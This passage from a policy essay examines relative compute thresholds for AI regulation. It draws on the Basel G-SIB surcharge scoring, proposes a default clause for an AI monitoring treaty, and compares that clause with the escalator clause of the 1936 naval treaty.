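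In 2013 the Basel Committee found that the category measuring how hard a bank would be to replace had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of assets. It capped scores in that category at 500 points.

Banks can also grow together without their scores rising. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) found that the totals for the indicators rose by 42% on average between 2013 and 2022, and the total for size by about 55%. A bank that grew by 55% therefore kept the same size score. Part of the rise came from a weaker euro, because supervisors add up the figures in euros.

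The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) records American banks' objection that if every bank reduced its risks by the same percentage, no bank's score would improve. The banks also pointed out that a strong dollar could raise their scores without any change in their business. The Federal Reserve kept the relative score to decide which banks belong on the list and to set a minimum for the surcharge, the extra capital a bank must hold. It added a second score with fixed divisors, so that banks could predict the effect of their own decisions, and applied the higher of the two resulting surcharges.

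The fixed score then became outdated, much as a fixed compute threshold does. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the fixed scores of the eight American banks on the list rose by 18% in total between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their relative scores fell by 3%. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six of the banks face higher surcharges under the American rules than under the Basel ones. Legislators who combine fixed and relative AI thresholds should expect the two to diverge much faster.

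The Federal Reserve has proposed dividing most of the fixed score's coefficients by 1.2 and then adjusting them all every year for economic growth and inflation, using a three-year average. It would make no adjustment if the average growth were negative, to avoid demanding more capital in a recession. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* calculates that the same indexing would have cut the coefficients by 39.4% by 2025 if it had begun in 2015. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the surcharge rules.

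The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) says that some banks also shrink temporarily around the reporting date to look smaller when supervisors measure them. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports the committee's finding that this behaviour explains about half of year-end contractions. In ISDA's *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), three industry associations reply that the evidence is not robust. The Federal Reserve's proposal would use averages over the year for several indicators that banks now measure on a single day.

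A developer can influence the threshold by choosing when to finish a training run, though it cannot shrink a run it has already finished. A leading developer that wants its rivals to stay covered could complete a record run on 2 January instead of 30 December. This would keep the threshold low for another year under yearly updates, but for only three months under quarterly updates.

The Federal Reserve proposes averaging economic growth over several years. Training runs would need a different kind of average because they can grow tenfold at once. If the records of three successive years are 6, 6 and 60 x 10^26 FLOP, the ordinary average is 24 x 10^26, so the threshold still quadruples. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 13 x 10^26, so the threshold roughly doubles.

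A drafter could also tie the threshold to an index that no single company controls, such as the world's stock of AI computing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites a forecast that this stock will grow 2.25-fold a year. But the stock can grow even when the largest run does not. If a threshold of 5 x 10^25 FLOP had risen at that rate from mid-2025 to the end of 2026, it would have reached 1.7 x 10^26. Only two of the seven models on Epoch AI's list that met the original threshold, Grok-3 and Grok 4, would have met the new one, even though the largest known run had not grown.

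## Using a relative threshold as the default in a deadlocked treaty

Published AI treaty proposals set their thresholds as fixed numbers, and most would ban large training runs rather than only monitor them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only four give a threshold. The other four focus on verification and leave the number open.

### The numbers in treaty proposals

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24. The lower threshold depends on hardware as well as risk. Owners could keep up to 16 H100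 chips outside monitored sites, and that many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example with much higher numbers, in which the US government halts runs above 10^27 FLOP and registers those above 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, uses the same two thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose only a ban, at 10^25. Miotti's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), put the ban at 10^24, so Miotti's figure rose a thousandfold in two years.

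| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Oversight above (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 | 1,000 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 100 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | – |

Miotti expects governments to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. The parties would review them in Geneva at least once a year, and a future international agency would take over the reviews. The articles on revision contain no voting rule, so they don't settle what happens if the parties cannot agree.

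In the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, an executive council, initially the United States and China, decides by consensus, and a proposed change fails without it. The head of the treaty's technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either government could therefore restore the old threshold within a month by withholding its approval.

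That matters because Scher and colleagues expect the computation needed for a given ability to fall threefold a year. At that rate, after three years of deadlock, developers could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model with abilities that required 2.7 x 10^25 FLOP when the deadlock began. The draft also bans research into better algorithms, partly to slow that decline.

### What a ban does to a relative threshold

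If a treaty bans every run above a cap C, and developers train up to the cap, the largest lawful run is C and the formula becomes:

threshold = C / k

With k = 100, this gives exactly the oversight thresholds of Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre. The formula would add nothing to the existing fixed numbers, because the threshold would stay at a hundredth of the cap until the parties changed the cap.

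Before developers reach the cap, the formula can set the lower threshold above the cap itself. The largest known run, Grok 4's, took about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. A hundredth of that run is 5 x 10^24 FLOP, or five times the cap. Every run large enough to need inspectors' approval would already be illegal, so they would have no lawful runs to monitor. A drafter who wants a relative lower threshold should therefore measure it from the cap and ignore runs that predate the treaty.

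One advantage of measuring from the cap is that a single decision moves both thresholds. If the parties cut the cap from 10^24 to 3.3 x 10^23, the oversight threshold falls to 3.3 x 10^21. They would also have to shrink the clusters that owners may keep unmonitored, because 16 H100s can complete a run at the new oversight threshold in about two and a half days.

### A default clause for a treaty that only monitors

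In a treaty that leaves developers free to train larger models, the frontier can keep growing and a formula has work to do. A short default clause might read:

> 1. Each party shall report every training run above the threshold within its jurisdiction, and shall let inspectors examine the resulting model.
> 2. The parties may set the threshold by consensus, for up to two years at a time.
> 3. When no such decision is in force, the threshold is one tenth of the largest run that the secretariat has verified. The secretariat shall publish this figure on 1 January each year.
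> 4. The secretariat shall measure all runs by one published method. It shall continue to count the verified runs of a party that withdraws.
> 5. Runs outside the parties' jurisdiction do not change the threshold. Any party that believes such a run exceeds the largest verified run may call a meeting, which shall take place within 30 days.

The time limit in paragraph 2 prevents an agreed number from becoming a permanent default. If the parties settle on 2 x 10^26 for 2028 and 2029 and then cannot agree on another number, the formula applies again in 2030. The common method in paragraph 4 is necessary because existing drafts count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues use either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

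Suppose the largest verified run is 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2027, the record grows fourfold a year, and the parties never agree on a number. The table compares the clause with two other defaults, a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP and one that falls by two-thirds each year to account for better algorithms.

| Start of year | Largest run (FLOP) | Formula, k = 10 | Frozen | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
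| 2027 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2028 | 4 x 10^27 | 4 x 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 x 10^25 |
| 2029 | 1.6 x 10^28 | 1.6 x 10^27 | 10^26 | 1.1 x 10^25 |
| 2030 | 6.4 x 10^28 | 6.4 x 10^27 | 10^26 | 3.7 x 10^24 |

By 2030 the formula's threshold is 64 times the frozen threshold and about 1,700 times the falling one. A new model as large as the 2027 record would be exempt under the formula but covered under the other two defaults.

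The three defaults also differ in how hard they are to enforce. A 90-day training run at 40% of top speed would need about two million H100s to reach the formula's 2030 threshold, 32,000 to reach the frozen threshold, and 1,200 to reach the falling threshold. Satellites can find a site with 32,000 H100s but could easily miss one with 1,200. Faster chips will make all three sites smaller by 2030. Governments that choose a falling default for safety may therefore end up with a threshold their inspectors cannot enforce.

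### When the forecast fails

The clause also has to work if the largest training run stops growing, as it did in the public record after mid-2025. If the largest run is still 10^27 in 2030, the formula gives 10^26 every year, the same as a fixed threshold. Smaller developers who expected relief from a rising threshold would get none.

If a party hides a record training run, the threshold stays too low, and other developers, including that party's own, report more runs than they should. When inspectors discover the hidden run, the threshold should rise for everyone except the party that hid it. Otherwise, that party's smaller developers would benefit from the discovery.

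The secretariat doesn't need perfect proof to verify a run. Ansari argues, by analogy with nuclear inspections, that hardware for checking a treaty should reliably show signs of tampering but does not have to be tamper-proof.

A withdrawal would cause more trouble without paragraph 4. Suppose the country with the largest run, 1.6 x 10^28, leaves in 2029, and the largest run among the remaining parties is 4 x 10^27. If the secretariat stopped counting the departed country's run, the threshold would fall from 1.6 x 10^27 to 4 x 10^26. Developers in the remaining countries would take on new duties because a competitor was no longer bound by the treaty, and their governments might leave too. Paragraph 4 keeps the threshold at 1.6 x 10^27, but the treaty then covers only runs within a factor of 2.5 of the largest remaining one until another party catches up with the departed country.

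The hardest case is a country outside the treaty that builds the largest model. In 2028 the parties' record is 4 x 10^27. If a non-party completes a run of 5 x 10^28 and that run counts, the threshold rises to 5 x 10^27, which is larger than any run by a party, so nobody would have to report anything. A government that never joined could end the monitoring this way, and the secretariat would have no right to check whether its run was real. A cap on the threshold's yearly rise would only delay this.

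Paragraph 5 avoids the problem by excluding outside runs from the formula, but developers in member states would then have to report runs less than a hundredth the size of the world's largest, while their foreign rival reports nothing. They could fairly complain about the expense, but not that the treaty stopped them from catching up, because they would still be free to train a model of any size. Under a ban, they could make that complaint too, and governments would come under strong pressure to count outside runs or abandon the cap.

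### Who gains from blocking a vote

Under a consensus rule, any government that prefers the default to a proposed threshold can block the change, so the choice of default affects which governments have a reason to block it. Suppose that in 2030 someone proposes a compromise threshold of 10^27 FLOP. One government has the leading developer, which made the record run and also sells several smaller models. A second has a follower whose largest run used 2 x 10^27 FLOP, and a third has no large developers.

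If the default is frozen at 10^26, the third government has the most reason to refuse the compromise. It receives reports on other countries' models with little burden on itself, and the compromise would end reports on runs between 10^26 and 10^27. The leader's government might also refuse, to keep foreign rivals under the rule. If the formula sets the default, the threshold is 6.4 x 10^27 and the follower's developer owes no reports. The follower's government blocks the compromise because it would cover that developer's best model.

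| Default | Threshold in 2030 (FLOP) | Most likely to block a compromise of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10^26 | States without large developers, and leaders that want their rivals covered |
| Formula | 6.4 x 10^27 | Followers, and leaders with many smaller models |
| Falling | 3.7 x 10^24 | States that worry about small, capable models and have few developers of their own |

States without large developers may change their minds about a falling default once the threshold is low enough to cover many of their own companies.

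Delay also helps different governments under each default. Under the formula, the threshold rises with every record training run, so a government that wants wide coverage has a weaker position each year and should make concessions early. The government of the leading company's country has reason to wait, because that company's next run can raise the default. If the default falls over time instead, the pressure is on governments with many developers, which have to ask for the vote.

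### The naval treaty of 1936

Governments faced similar choices over battleships before the Second World War. Japan left the Second London Naval Conference in January 1936, and in March the United States, France, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed a treaty without it. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships to 35,000 tons, not counting fuel. It also required each party to tell the others the size and guns of a planned ship at least four months before laying the keel, much as a developer might notify a regulator before training a model.

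The treaty limited guns to 14 inches, with an automatic default to 16 if any party to the earlier Washington treaty had not accepted 14 by April 1937 at the latest. A telegram in the US State Department's records describes a British plan to ask Japan whether it wanted to be the only government opposing the smaller gun. Japan, which was outside the new treaty, did not accept the 14-inch limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches for all the treaty's members.

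The procedure for tonnage, known as the escalator clause, was slower. If a country outside the treaty ordered or built a ship over the limits, any party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the other parties by how much it would exceed the limits and why, then spend three months trying to agree with them on keeping the excess small.

By early 1938 the three powers had heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, as Time reported. Work on the first, *Yamato*, had begun on 4 November 1937 (History Skills, *The Yamato battleship*). On 5 February the three governments told Japan that they would resume their freedom of action unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were false (Hansard, 1938). A week later Japan refused and also declined to discuss future limits, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the British Parliament on 14 February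 (Hansard, 1938).

Hull (1938), the US Secretary of State, admitted in a telegram on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He relied on Japan's refusal to disclose its plans, although the clause required an actual ship or an order for one. Johnson, an American diplomat in London, said that the French could not confirm reports of such a ship either, and that they had warned that breaking the limit would have grave consequences for France.

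Johnson also reported a private attempt to avoid escalation, in which the Japanese ambassador asked what assurances would be enough. British officials wanted Japan to state that it had neither built nor planned any oversized ships, disclose its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and give warning before any change. The attempt failed. By April, Japan had been building *Yamato* for five months. That month, Japanese naval circles said that American escalation would force Japan to build bigger ships, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, a press report from the time.

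The three parties now had to find a new number. Kennedy, the American ambassador, reported that Britain thought even a high limit better than none, and that France feared a wider building race in Europe. The United States had at first wanted no limit, but in May it offered 45,000 tons as the lowest figure it would accept (Hull). When the British pressed again, Hull instructed Kennedy to offer them a choice between 45,000 tons and complete freedom for each power.

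Britain gave way, and on 30 June the First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, announced the new limit and told Parliament that it was higher than the government had wanted (Hansard). Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being. Italy joined the agreement in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

The new limit was still too low to match the ship that had prompted it. *Yamato* weighed about 70,000 tons fully loaded, over 20% more than the largest Allied battleships, according to PBS's *Gigantic Hull*. In October 1942, American naval intelligence still estimated the *Yamato* class at 35,000 tons, NavWeaps reports.

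### How far the comparison holds

Article 29 of the naval treaty states that none of its provisions sets a precedent for future treaties, but the treaty's history is still useful on two points.

One is secrecy. A limit tied to the largest verified ship would have stayed at 35,000 tons for years, and the parties would not have waited that long, since they acted on a refusal to answer. The AI clause should likewise let a party call a meeting when a foreign government refuses to discuss a suspected run, without having to prove that it took place. The clause could also list in advance the assurances that would settle the matter, as the British tried to do when it was almost too late.

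The other is bargaining power. Hull could insist on 45,000 tons because the default was no limit, which suited the United States much better than Britain or France. Under the AI clause, a failed meeting would leave the formula in force. The strongest party could still refuse a compromise, but it could not threaten to end all limits unless it was prepared to leave the treaty.

A larger training run abroad is a much weaker reason to raise an AI threshold than *Yamato* was to raise the battleship limit. Raising the tonnage limit let the parties build ships to match Japan's. The AI treaty never prevented anyone from training a larger model, so raising its monitoring threshold only reduces the number of models that inspectors see.

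Ships were also slower to build than AI models and easier to compare. *Yamato* took almost three years from keel-laying to launch, so the parties had time for three months of talks. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 40% in three months, and a developer may start and finish a record run while diplomats are meeting. A 35,000-ton ship had about the same military value in 1938 as in 1936, whereas better algorithms make a FLOP limit outdated much sooner.
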